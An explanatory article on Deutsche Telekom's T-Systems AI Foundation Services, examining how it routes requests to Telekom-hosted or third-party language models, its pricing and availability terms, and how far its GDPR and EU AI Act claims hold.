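# T-Systems AI Foundation Services: how Deutsche Telekom hosts large language models for companies and public bodies

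## What T-Systems sells and how a request is handled

T-Systems, the IT services subsidiary of the German telecommunications group Deutsche Telekom, sells AI Foundation Services, a family of products that let companies and public bodies use large language models without running the models themselves. The company's older business is outsourcing and data centres. Euro Security's *From pioneer to market leader* lists milestones including an outsourcing contract with Shell in 2008, a data centre at Biere in 2014 and the Open Telekom Cloud in 2016. That public cloud is now called T Cloud Public, and it hosts most of the models that Telekom operates.

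A large language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time by computing what is likely to come next. A token is typically a word or part of a word, and sellers charge by the token. After suitable training, the continuation is an answer, a summary or working code. Business software usually reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), an agreed format for sending requests from one program to another. LLM Serving, the core of the product family, is a single API for all the models on offer.

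Telekom can run only some of those models itself. The makers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameters of their strongest models, and customers use those models through hyperscalers, the very large American cloud companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon). T-Systems therefore hosts open-weight models and resells access to the closed ones.

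### From LLM Hub to AI Foundation Services

The service used to be called LLM Hub. MetaCPAN's *Langertha::Engine::TSystems*, the documentation of a programmers' toolkit, still gives both names, and the web address to which customers send their requests still contains "llmhub".

T-Systems announced on 11 December 2024 that it would host Teuken-7B, a German research model (*Boost for digital sovereignty*, 2024). A consortium led by two Fraunhofer institutes had trained the model on the JUWELS supercomputer in Jülich to handle all 24 official EU languages, in a publicly funded project with a budget of about €14 million. Deutsche Telekom presented itself as the first provider to offer the model commercially and already used the name AI Foundation Services.

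T-Systems officially launched the platform two months later, on 12 February 2025, with more than 15 models. In the launch release, T-Systems (2025) said that compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, was "ensured" and that the platform was safe for sensitive fields such as healthcare, defence and public administration. It also claimed sovereignty, quoting its chief executive, Ferri Abolhassan: "It would be hard to achieve greater sovereignty in the use of AI." All three claims still appear in some form on the product page of December 2026, *30+ models. One API. Zero compliance headaches*, where the company also promises to deliver the service in line with its own obligations under the EU's AI Act.

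The release contained an inconsistency that has never been fully resolved. T-Systems wrote that "all models and services" ran in Telekom data centres in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands. In the next sentence, it offered OpenAI and Anthropic models through Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The first statement can be true only of the models that Telekom operates.

The catalogue has since grown, and most of its early models are gone. The service specifications, the binding contract document for LLM Serving, list the available models. The German edition of April 2025, T-Systems' *LLM-Serving-Service* (2025), lists 22 models, including Teuken-7B. The edition of 30 July 2026, T-Systems' *LLM Serving Service* (2026), lists 33. It no longer includes Teuken-7B and keeps only three of the original 22, all of them embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching and do not generate text.

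The contract lets Telekom add and remove models as it sees fit. In practice, it now publishes retirement dates and runs the old model alongside its suggested replacement until then. The overlap can be short. T-Systems marked GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, as new in November 2026 and will retire it on 31 December in favour of GLM 5.4. Customers should therefore expect to retest their applications often.

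### One request, two routes

Suppose a town hall wants its software to summarise incoming letters. An administrator logs in to T-Systems' self-service portal and generates an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer and unlocks the models in its plan. A programmer then installs OpenAI's software library, which works because T-Systems copied the format of OpenAI's interface. According to T-Systems' instructions for a first request, the programmer only has to set the key and the address of T-Systems' endpoint, the point on the network that receives requests. Code already written for OpenAI needs little other change.

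Each request contains the text of a letter, an instruction and the name of a model. It travels encrypted to the endpoint in Telekom's data centre, where the model name determines what happens next.

If the name is "gpt-oss-120b", the request stays with Telekom. GPT-OSS 120B is an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, and Telekom runs it on T Cloud Public in Germany. The servers generate the summary and return it. Telekom does not permanently store the letter or the summary, and does not train models on them. By default, it briefly caches recently processed text so that the model does not have to process a repeated passage again, but the customer can switch this off.

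If a request names one of the GPT-6 models, Telekom forwards it to Microsoft, which runs the model on its own infrastructure and returns the answer through the same interface. A customer who chooses such a third-party model accepts the provider's terms, including its privacy terms, and the provider may use subcontractors anywhere in the world. According to T-Systems' *Enterprise Trust*, the GPT-6 models run on Microsoft's cloud in Sweden, Claude Opus 5.5 on a European region of Google Cloud or on Microsoft's cloud, and Gemini 4 Argon on Google Cloud "worldwide".

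So one word in the code determines which company handles the town's letters, in which country and under whose terms. T-Systems says so openly: "Selecting a model is selecting its data-handling regime." It also advertises the switch as a convenience, since a programmer can change models from one request to the next without a new contract. This convenience is also the risk, because the data can start going to another company without any other change to the program.

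The maker's name also doesn't reliably show whether a request stays within Telekom. OpenAI built both GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-6.2 Astra, but of the two, only requests for GPT-6.2 Astra leave Telekom. In July 2026 Telekom ran Mistral Small 4 itself but forwarded requests for Mistral Medium 3 to Google Cloud, so a customer who picked Mistral because the company is French could still have its requests sent to an American cloud. T-Systems lets customers restrict their selection to Telekom-operated models. A cautious buyer would want to build that restriction into its own systems rather than rely on each programmer to remember it, particularly because the contract makes the customer alone responsible for checking that a chosen model is lawful for its data.

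### SmartChat and the services made to order

For office workers, most of whom will never use an API, T-Systems sells SmartChat, a browser chatbot that answers questions about an organisation's own documents. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and sends them with the question to the language model. The model can therefore answer from text that was not in its training data, and it doesn't need retraining when a document changes.

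T Cloud Public's *AI Foundation Services* describes more than 50 settings for this search and a database in the customer's own private section of the cloud. Departments can build assistants for particular jobs, such as legal review or HR support, and other programs can reach SmartChat through its own API. SmartChat sends the retrieved passages to the language model with the question, so if the model is a third party's, extracts from internal documents go to that provider.

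The advertised benefits deserve caution. In its flyer *AI SmartChat*, T-Systems claims average savings of €5 million a year per 1,000 employees but does not show how it calculated the figure. On one page it also promises to cut processing times by "up to 90%", and on another to cut document processing times by 25 to 50%.

Customers with heavier needs can rent dedicated instances, which are graphics processors (the chips that run the models) reserved for them alone. The shared service slows down when many customers call the same model at once, whereas the speed of a dedicated instance depends only on the customer's own traffic. T-Systems will also negotiate guarantees on response time for dedicated instances. There is no list price. According to T-Systems' *Dedicated LLM Serving*, the customer pays one fixed monthly fee for the hardware and another for its operation.

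Fine-tuning means training an existing open-weight model further on the customer's own examples, which can teach it a house style or a specialised task. T-Systems listed fine-tuning as a ready-made service at launch but now offers it as project work "where a use case justifies" the effort. Installation on the customer's own premises is also possible, but the contract only obliges Telekom to check whether the site is suitable and, if so, to deliver a custom solution there. Consulting and implementation help cost €1,144.45 a day.

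### What it costs

T-Systems sells the shared service in three standard plans, Essential, Professional and Agentic, with monthly minimums of €1,000, €3,000 and €5,000. The price per token is the same in each. The more expensive plans allow more requests per minute and give access to premium models such as Claude Opus, which Essential customers cannot use. According to T-Systems' *Pricing*, the customer pays the minimum or the actual usage, whichever is higher.

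Take an organisation that sends 100 million tokens a month and receives 20 million back. On GPT-OSS 120B, at €0.20 per million input tokens and €0.65 per million output tokens, the list price is

$$100 \times €0.20 + 20 \times €0.65 = €33.$$

The bill is €1,000. The organisation would need to send about 3 billion input tokens, roughly thirty times the traffic, to use up the minimum on this model. At the Essential plan's maximum rate of 400,000 input tokens a minute, that would take 126 hours.

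The same workload costs a very different amount on other models. The prices below for Telekom-operated models come from *AI Foundation Services*, the home page of T-Systems' documentation, as of November 2026. Those for third-party models come from the July 2026 specifications.

| Model | Operated by | Input, € per million | Output, € per million | 100m in, 20m out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Telekom | 0.20 | 0.65 | €33 |
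| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Telekom | 0.30 | 1.20 | €54 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Telekom | 0.50 | 2.50 | €100 |
| GLM 5.3 | Telekom | 1.40 | 4.40 | €228 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 1.49 | 8.91 | €327 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Microsoft | 4.50 | 27.00 | €990 |

Every line is below the €1,000 minimum, so an Essential customer with this workload would pay the same whichever model it chose. It would save nothing by picking a small model on German servers or by moving to servers elsewhere. The price differences affect the bill only at higher volumes. Repeated text then also costs less, because T-Systems charges 15 per cent of the input price for tokens it can serve from the cache.

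Small customers once had a cheaper option. An earlier T-Systems price list, *Plans & Pricing*, included a Basic plan at €3.53 per million tokens, with no minimum and a limit of 20 requests a minute. At that rate, the 120 million tokens in the example would have cost about €424. Tokens have since become far cheaper, but the smallest regular bill for this customer has more than doubled. The remaining options for experiments are a free trial key and test models that T-Systems advises against using in production or with real data.

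### What the 99.5 per cent covers

T-Systems advertises availability of 99.5 per cent "during supported business hours". The specifications define those hours as Monday to Friday, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., without nationwide public holidays, and the formula is

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{total service minutes} - \text{downtime minutes}}{\text{total service minutes}} \times 100.$$

A month with 21 working days has 21 × 8 × 60 = 10,080 service minutes, and the service may be down for half a per cent of them, or about 50 minutes. Nights and weekends do not count, so the service could fail every evening at six and still reach 100 per cent availability. This may be enough for a town hall that closes at five, but it guarantees very little to a customer hotline that answers around the clock.

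Even in business hours, Telekom's availability commitment excludes maintenance of any length, force majeure, faults on the customer's side and outages at third-party providers. If Microsoft's servers are down for a day, every GPT-6 request fails, but Telekom has not breached the commitment because its responsibility ends at its own endpoint. The commitment also does not cover speed. T-Systems' *Shared vs Dedicated LLM Serving* describes the published limits on tokens and requests as ceilings that the company does not commit to deliver, and says that real throughput can be "substantially lower" at peak times.

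If Telekom alone is to blame for a shortfall in availability, the customer can claim a credit by email within three months. On the Essential plan, the credit is €50 for availability between 99.3 and 99.5 per cent, €100 between 95 and 99.3 per cent, and €250 below 95 per cent, which means more than eight hours of counted downtime in a 21-day month. Under the earlier terms, in T-Systems' *Service Levels*, Telekom promised 99.9 per cent, which allowed about ten minutes of downtime in the same month, a fifth of what is now allowed.

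### Customers and competitors

The largest named customer group is Thüga, a Munich company whose network includes around 100 municipal energy and water utilities. Thüga signed a framework agreement with Telekom so that each utility does not have to arrange its own AI service. Müller's company announcement, *Public utilities rely on sovereign AI solutions from Deutsche Telekom*, describes an "Enterprise GPT" under this agreement that searches work instructions and operating manuals, drafts replies to customers and press releases, and helps the back office compare offers. SmartChat does the same tasks, although the announcement mentions T Cloud Public and not AI Foundation Services.

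A framework agreement normally sets the terms on which members may order. Müller does not say how many utilities have ordered, how many users there are or what the contract is worth, so the agreement's practical effect is hard to tell. "Around 100 utilities" refers to the size of the network, not the number of customers.

The town of Nettetal, near the Dutch border, pays T-Systems by the token for access to the models, and its head of municipal IT, Thorsten Rode, praises the mix of sovereignty and choice. DeutschlandGPT put its school model, BildungsLLM, on the platform, according to T-Systems' *AI for the future of education* (2025). Mobil ISC, a public buyer in the health sector, awarded a contract for Smartchat, presumably a T-Systems product, for use with social data (TED, *Implementierung sowie Nutzung von Smartchat*, 2026). T-Systems also uses the platform for the assistant on its own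 website, according to Telecompaper's *T-Systems introduces own AI chat assistant*. These examples show that public bodies buy the service. It is unknown how heavily they use it or whether they mostly choose Telekom-operated or third-party models. The choice of models matters more for judging T-Systems' claims.

European rivals sell much the same open-weight models. The German hosting company IONOS offers models from Meta and Alibaba's Qwen series in its AI Model Hub, and replaces them at a similar pace. It retired Teuken-7B on 16 April 2026 and pointed customers to a small Qwen model. Another German provider, plusserver, advertises dedicated graphics processors at a predictable monthly cost for its *plusAI* service, which makes it more like T-Systems' dedicated instances than its token plans. Since anyone may host an open-weight model, T-Systems can hardly stand out by offering GPT-OSS or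 Qwen. Its main selling point is that customers can get those models and the American ones under one contract with a German company.

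## What "GDPR-compliant" covers

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs almost every use of personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. It sets different duties for the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a town hall uses a language model hosted by Telekom to summarise residents' letters, the town hall is the controller and Telekom is its processor. The two need a data processing agreement, in which the processor agrees to follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure and bring in other companies only with the controller's permission.

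Further rules apply when personal data leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), or when someone outside it gets access to them. Lawyers call either case a transfer to a third country. The simplest basis for such a transfer is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that the country offers "essentially equivalent" protection. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* lists standard contractual clauses, ready-made contract terms from the Commission, as another basis. A sender who relies on these clauses must check for itself whether the other country's law undermines them.

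A seller who calls a service "GDPR-compliant" might mean that the data stay in the EU, or that the host meets its duties as a processor. A buyer might also take it to mean that its own use of the service will be lawful. Telekom can promise where the data are kept and how it handles them, because it controls its servers and staff. It can't promise that the town hall's use is lawful, because that depends on whether the town had a legal basis for putting the letters through a model, sent only the data it needed, informed the residents and deleted the summaries in time. A town could break the GDPR even if it ran the model on its own servers. The German hosting company mittwald, which also offers language models, tells customers in *Data protection* that compliance depends on the specific use.

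### What happens to the data

Telekom makes very different promises for the two kinds of model. The table follows the trust page in T-Systems' documentation as of December 2026 and gives the contract's wording where it differs.

| | Telekom-operated model | Third-party model |
|---|---|---|
| Place of processing | Germany; under the contract, the EEA or any country with an adequacy decision | The provider decides; may be worldwide |
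| Storage | No permanent storage, but a short-lived cache | Provider's terms |
| Who can view the data | Neither Telekom nor third parties | Provider's terms |
| Use for training | None | Provider's terms |
| Whose terms apply | Telekom's, plus the model's licence | Telekom's, plus Microsoft's or Google's |

The contract is weaker than the trust page on two points in the Telekom column. It does not limit processing to Germany. T-Systems also promised in the April 2025 contract that neither Telekom nor third parties could view the data, but the corresponding section of the July 2026 edition omits this promise. Since the contract prevails, a customer that cares about either point should have it written into the data processing agreement, which T-Systems offers to tailor.

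"Provider's terms" means that Telekom gives no assurance of its own and the customer has to look for one in the provider's documents. It does not mean that Microsoft or Google trains models on the town's letters. Under T-Systems' July 2026 contract, using a third-party model also creates an agreement directly between the customer and the provider. Under the GDPR, a processor that brings in another processor remains fully liable to the controller for the second processor's failures. But if something goes wrong, Telekom could use the direct agreement to argue that Microsoft is the customer's own contractor and that the customer should take its complaint there. This is another point to settle before sending any personal data.

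### The prefix cache

Telekom describes its storage policy as "zero data retention", with the prefix cache as an exception. This cache stores the intermediate results a language model computes as it processes a prompt token by token. Each result depends only on the text up to that point, so the server can reuse the results if the next request begins with exactly the same tokens. A clerk who asks five questions about one long letter gets faster answers if the letter comes first and the question last. If one character near the start changes, the server must recompute everything after it.

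By default, only requests with the same API key can reuse a cached entry, according to T-Systems' *Prefix caching*. A programmer can extend this to the whole organisation, or to a "global" pool that all customers of the model share. T-Systems warns against using the global pool for confidential prompts. One reason is that each response includes the number of tokens that came from the cache. Another customer who guessed the opening of a prompt could in principle learn that someone had recently sent it, although the guess would have to match roughly a thousand tokens.

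To switch the cache off, the programmer must set "save_cache" to false in every request. T-Systems gives no fixed deletion time for its own models. Its contract gives the period only as "a limited time", and the server deletes entries when memory runs short. Claude models, by contrast, cache only text the programmer has marked, and the entries expire a few minutes after their last use.

T-Systems' server logs store IP addresses and "requested content", among other data, for up to seven days to fend off attacks, according to the privacy notice for LLM Serving (T-Systems, 2024). In standard notices like this one, "requested content" usually means the web address a user opened, not the text of a prompt, but a customer with sensitive data should ask T-Systems whether that is the case here.

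### The customer carries the legal risk

Under the contract, Telekom "cannot and will not verify" whether a customer is allowed to use a model for its data. The customer assures Telekom that it has checked this and waives claims against Telekom arising from unlawful use. It also indemnifies Telekom, which means it pays if residents or authorities bring claims against Telekom. It must do so "upon first request", which in German contracts generally means paying before disputing the claim, and it must also cover the cost of the necessary legal defence.

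If a town hall sends youth welfare files to Gemini without a legal basis and a parent sues Telekom, the town pays under its indemnity to Telekom. If Telekom leaks the same files from its own servers through poor security, the indemnity does not apply, because it covers only claims caused by the town's unlawful use.

This division largely follows the GDPR, under which the controller is responsible for its own decisions. It is still hard on small customers, because each town has to assess Microsoft's chain of subcontractors itself, although Telekom selects the partner companies and can study their terms once for everyone. Customers also have to request the data processing agreement. A town that starts sending letters to the service without one breaches the GDPR, even if every letter stays in Germany.

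### How the wording changed

T-Systems used to apply "GDPR-compliant" much more freely, both in Deutsche Telekom's launch release and in its own *FAQ*. An early version of the *FAQ*, whose price plans match those in the April 2025 contract, stated that Microsoft, Amazon and Google hosted the closed models "in a GDPR-compliant manner". The April 2025 contract already warned that those providers could use subcontractors anywhere in the world. T-Systems' *Changelog* (2026) dates the next version of the documentation to May 2026.

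The documentation of August 2026 was inconsistent about where third-party models process data. In the model list, T-Systems listed "EU" as the processing location for all of them, including Gemini. On the trust page of the same version, it wrote that their processing "may be worldwide". Both could be true if "EU" meant the usual location and "worldwide" meant what the contract permits. But a data protection officer has to plan for what the contract permits, and someone who read only the model list would not have known that this might include processing outside the EU.

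The August trust page also said, without qualification, that data sent to third-party models would not be used for training. By December, that entry read "Per third-party provider's terms", and the claim of GDPR compliance covered only the hosting of Telekom-operated models instead of the whole service. T-Systems' current *FAQ* likewise calls only the T Cloud GDPR-compliant and describes the closed models as "forwarded".

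In November 2026, T-Systems' start page still made the broad promise "Your prompts are not used to train models", although it also advertised partner models. An archived page, T-Systems' *Overview*, carried the line "Your data never leaves the EU" above a newer model list that marked Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol as "Worldwide". A notice tells visitors that the page is out of date. The more practical problem is that model locations change quickly, so checking a model's location only at the time of purchase is not enough. The December trust page puts GPT-6.1 Sol in Sweden, while Claude Haiku 5.5, which the November list placed in the EU, may now run on Google Cloud "worldwide".

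### SmartChat's privacy notice and its flyer

In its SmartChat privacy notice of 9 February, T-Systems (2026) makes some of the strongest promises in the product family. It promises that all data is stored and processed on the Open Telekom Cloud and that nobody outside the EU can access it, even for technical support from the United States. The previous notice (T-Systems, 2024) allowed Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce to host customer data in Europe, with possible access by administrators in the US.

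In its flyer, however, T-Systems offers SmartChat with GPT-5 and Gemini, says all data stay in Europe and promises "full GDPR compliance". Telekom cannot run either model on its own cloud, and according to the flyer, only "a selection" of the models runs there.

The two documents are consistent if the notice covers less than it seems to. It names T-Systems as the controller and mostly deals with login details and server logs. The customer is the controller for the letters and documents that employees put into SmartChat, so the notice may not cover them. But the notice also mentions the chatbot's connection to a language model "in the Open Telekom Cloud", which suggests that its drafters had only Telekom-operated models in mind. Either way, a customer can't rely on the notice once an employee selects GPT-5. The flyer's statement about Europe is harder to reconcile with Telekom's contract,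 which lets the third-party providers process data worldwide.

Telekom's best reply is that it tells customers this and lets them act on it. The trust page names the cloud company and usually the region for each third-party model. The start page advises customers to begin with a T Cloud model if one fits the job. *Where your company's knowledge converges*, T-Systems' product page for SmartChat, describes a single setting that restricts a workspace or the entire installation to models in Germany. T-Systems also makes the fair point there that many employees will paste company data into a public chatbot if their employer offers no approved one. A customer that uses the restriction and signs the data processing agreement gets hosting that deserves to be called GDPR-compliant.

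The reply is weaker for customers who want the American models, since Telekom could ask more of its partners for them. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), a public university, also forwards requests to Microsoft and Google, but its *Privacy Policy KI-Toolbox* commits to processing only in the EU. It also warns users that any personal information in a request goes to those companies unfiltered. T-Systems' standard contract has no comparable EU limit for third-party models.

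### What the certificates attest

T-Systems lists several certificates. ISO 27001 covers information security management, ISO 27018 the protection of personal data in public clouds, and ISO 27701 privacy management. C5 is a catalogue of cloud security requirements from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). For a C5 Type 2 report, an auditor tests whether the safeguards worked over a period of time, not just on one day.

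These documents are good evidence that Telekom runs its cloud carefully. But T-Systems says they cover the infrastructure of T Cloud Public and are "not a separate AIFS certificate" (AIFS is AI Foundation Services). They don't cover the partner models, and the list includes no certificate for the Industrial AI Cloud, Telekom's Munich data centre with Nvidia chips, where some Telekom-operated models run. In July 2026 the contract listed GLM 5.2 on both platforms, so even a customer that uses only Telekom-operated models has to ask where its model runs.

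The EU Cloud Code of Conduct relates more directly to the GDPR. It sets rules for cloud processors, and the Belgian data protection authority approved it in 2021. Under the GDPR, a processor can use adherence to such a code as evidence that it meets its duties. SCOPE Europe, the code's monitoring body, confirmed in its *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (2025) that 21 T Cloud Public services comply. It examined 39 of the code's requirements in depth and awarded the second of three levels, at which part of the evidence is supported by independent certificates and the rest by the company's own information.

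LLM Serving is not among the 21 verified services. The verification supports the claim that Telekom is a reliable processor for the underlying servers, but SCOPE Europe did not assess the model service, the prefix cache or the forwarding to Microsoft. The verification's expiry date is March 2026 on the cover, but according to the text it is valid for one year from December 2025. Either way, a buyer in December 2026 should ask for the successor verification.

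### A health insurer's letters

German law protects the data of people with health insurance more strictly than the GDPR does. T-Systems sold SmartChat for use with social data to Mobil ISC, the IT provider of four statutory health insurers. According to TED, Mobil ISC awarded the contract directly in March 2026, for €168,000 over 42 months, after concluding that no other product met all its requirements. It is unknown which models the insurers use.

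A statutory insurer might want to summarise letters in which members describe illnesses and ask for benefits. Section 80 of Book X of the German Social Code (SGB X) lets it give social data to a processor only if the processing takes place in the EEA, Switzerland or a country with an adequacy decision, and the insurer must notify its supervisory authority beforehand. Section 393 of Book V (SGB V) sets similar geographical limits for cloud services, and requires a C5 attestation and a business establishment in Germany. Telekom's contract refers to both sections and states that subcontractors at every level must be taken into account.

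With GPT-OSS 120B on T Cloud Public, the insurer can meet these conditions. The letters stay in Germany, Telekom has a German establishment, and T Cloud Public has a C5 Type 2 report. The insurer still has to sign the data processing agreement, notify the authority and clarify whether the C5 report for the infrastructure is enough for the model service running on it. Switching off the cache would be sensible. A clerk also has to check each summary. The contract prohibits using output about a particular person for decisions on insurance matters, so the clerk may use the summary to find the request in a long letter but not to decide it.

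Now the programmer changes the model name to GPT-6.2 Astra. Microsoft processes the letters in Sweden, which is in the EU, so the main location is still acceptable. But Microsoft may use subcontractors worldwide, and a single support company with access from a country without an adequacy decision would breach section 80. The insurer would have to trace the whole chain of subcontractors, rule out such access by contract and obtain Microsoft's own C5 report. With Gemini 4 Argon, which T-Systems lists only as "worldwide", the insurer could hardly show compliance.

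Telekom Healthcare's *T-Systems SmartChat* advertises the chatbot as "ideally suited for processing sensitive health data". This claim is defensible for the models Telekom operates. An insurer that lets its staff use the full catalogue takes on a risk that the advertisement does not mention, and it would have to pay for the consequences under the indemnity.

### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

If a subcontractor in the chain is American, the insurer depends on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 adequacy decision for American companies that sign up to its rules. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, the second in 2020, because US surveillance practices did not meet European standards, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts.

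On 3 September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed the first challenge to the current framework, brought by the French politician Philippe Latombe. He appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October, asking it to annul the adequacy decision, according to EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025).

In 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the framework's rules against American companies, may no longer be independent of the president. The privacy organisation noyb argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling has major implications for the transfers. Its founder, Max Schrems, whose cases brought down both earlier arrangements, announced a new lawsuit in July (Rath, 2026, *Datentransfers in die USA*). But representatives of the Commission and the US government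 said in November that neither the ruling nor the litigation endangers the framework (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Until then the framework is valid and companies may rely on it. If it were invalidated, an ordinary company could try to continue its transfers under standard contractual clauses. But section 80 requires an adequacy decision for such transfers, so a statutory health insurer would have to stop using any third-party model that involves processing in the US. It could still use a Telekom-operated model to summarise letters in Germany.

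## What the AI Act claim covers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use, and the large models inside them according to their capabilities. T-Systems makes only a narrow promise about the Act. On its product page, it describes the service as "Delivered in line with Telekom's obligations under the EU AI Act." In the contract, it repeats this promise in legal language and adds, "No further obligations or guarantees are assumed." In return, the customer promises to use the service in accordance with the Act.

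Telekom has to obey the AI Act whether or not it promises to. The promise still has some value, because a customer could treat a breach of the Act as a breach of contract. But that value is limited by Telekom's duties under the Act, which are few for most of the service.

### Providers and deployers

The Act distinguishes models, such as GPT-OSS 120B, from systems, such as a chatbot built on that model. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system in its work.

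The European Commission (2025) explained in its July guidelines how it applies these terms to general-purpose models, which can handle a wide range of tasks. If a company develops a model and uploads it to someone else's repository, the developer is the provider. The Commission's examples don't include a host that downloads an open-weight model and charges for its answers, but the same reasoning should apply, because Telekom didn't develop or commission the model. OpenAI therefore remains the provider of GPT-OSS 120B on Telekom's servers, as do Mistral for Mistral Small 4 and Zhipu for GLM 5.4. Telekom does even less with third-party models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, because it only forwards the requests.

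The exception is a model whose maker has clearly excluded the EU market. A company that builds such a model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider. Most of Telekom's open-weight models come under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, neither of which has a territorial restriction. Telekom would still have to check the licence of each new model.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic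 operations. A customer that builds on an open-weight model may therefore get less documentation from the model's provider than a customer that builds on a closed one, and the Act does not require Telekom to supply the missing documentation if it only hosts the model.

T-Systems sells SmartChat, by contrast, as a finished chatbot under its own name. That very probably makes T-Systems the provider of an AI system, and a town hall that uses SmartChat its deployer. If the town instead builds its own chatbot on the LLM Serving API and offers it under the town's name, the town is both provider and deployer, and has more of the legal work to do than it would with SmartChat.

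### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

According to the European Commission, anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this applies when the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

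Ordinary projects come nowhere near this. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Suppose a utility company fine-tunes Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters, on 10 million tokens of its own letters, or some 20,000 pages:

$$6 \times (31 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{7} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations.}$$

Even the lower of the two substitute thresholds, 3.3 × 10²², is about 18,000 times higher. The utility would need around 180 billion tokens to reach it.

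If a project crossed the threshold, the customer would probably be the provider even if Telekom's engineers had done the work. In examples from the Commission's guidelines, a company that hires a contractor to develop a model and then markets it is the provider, and the contractor is not. The customer's duties as provider would cover only the modification. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

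### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026, the EU changed several of the Act's dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table combines the text of that law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), with the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty to promote staff's AI literacy |
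| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure by chatbots; fines for model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026; bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 |
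| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive areas such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The Omnibus also relaxed the literacy duty, so companies must support their staff's AI skills but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

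The postponement gives no extra time to providers of chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. These systems must let people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

The AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images or sound to make the output detectable as artificial. This marking duty took effect only days ago for SmartChat, which was on sale before August. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, but SmartChat also drafts new text. T-Systems does not mention marking in the list of AI Act commitments on its trust page, so buyers may want to ask how SmartChat marks its output.

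### Telekom's own checks

According to Deutsche Telekom's *The EU AI Act at Telekom*, a team of experts from across the group reviewed all its AI applications in the EU for practices the Act prohibits and found no indication of any, inside the company or in its products. Everything Telekom uses or sells must also pass a Digital Trust Assessment, an internal review of security and data privacy. This review has included an ethics assessment for AI since 2020, and Telekom is gradually adding the Act's requirements to it. Companies that join the EU AI Pact, a voluntary scheme, also commit to identifying their high-risk systems.

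This is reasonable evidence that Telekom takes the Act seriously, but it is the company's own account and includes no results for AI Foundation Services. It is also unclear whether Telekom has repeated the review for the bans that took effect on 2 December. Those bans could affect the image generators in its catalogue, although OpenAI and Google are presumably responsible for the main safeguards.

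Telekom publicly supports the Act in general terms. It says that it implements the Act "responsibly" and that lawful technology development needs clear requirements for both Telekom and its business partners. It takes no position on the postponement in these statements.

### "Built for regulated work"

T-Systems makes its AI Act promise under the heading "Built for regulated work". On an older product page, it calls AI Foundation Services "the only European platform enabling regulated industries to innovate securely and at scale". T-Systems implies that the service suits hospitals, insurers and public authorities because they need AI that complies with the law and this service does.

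Like the "GDPR-compliant" claim, Telekom's AI Act promise covers only its own duties, not the customer's. If Telekom's duties are light and the hospital's are heavy, the conclusion can be false even though both premises are true.

The AI Act's obligations are heaviest for high-risk AI systems. According to *High-risk AI systems*, published by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), a system can fall into this category in two ways. It can be part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent safety assessment. Or it can serve a listed purpose in one of eight sensitive areas, which include education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document and test it, and make human oversight possible.

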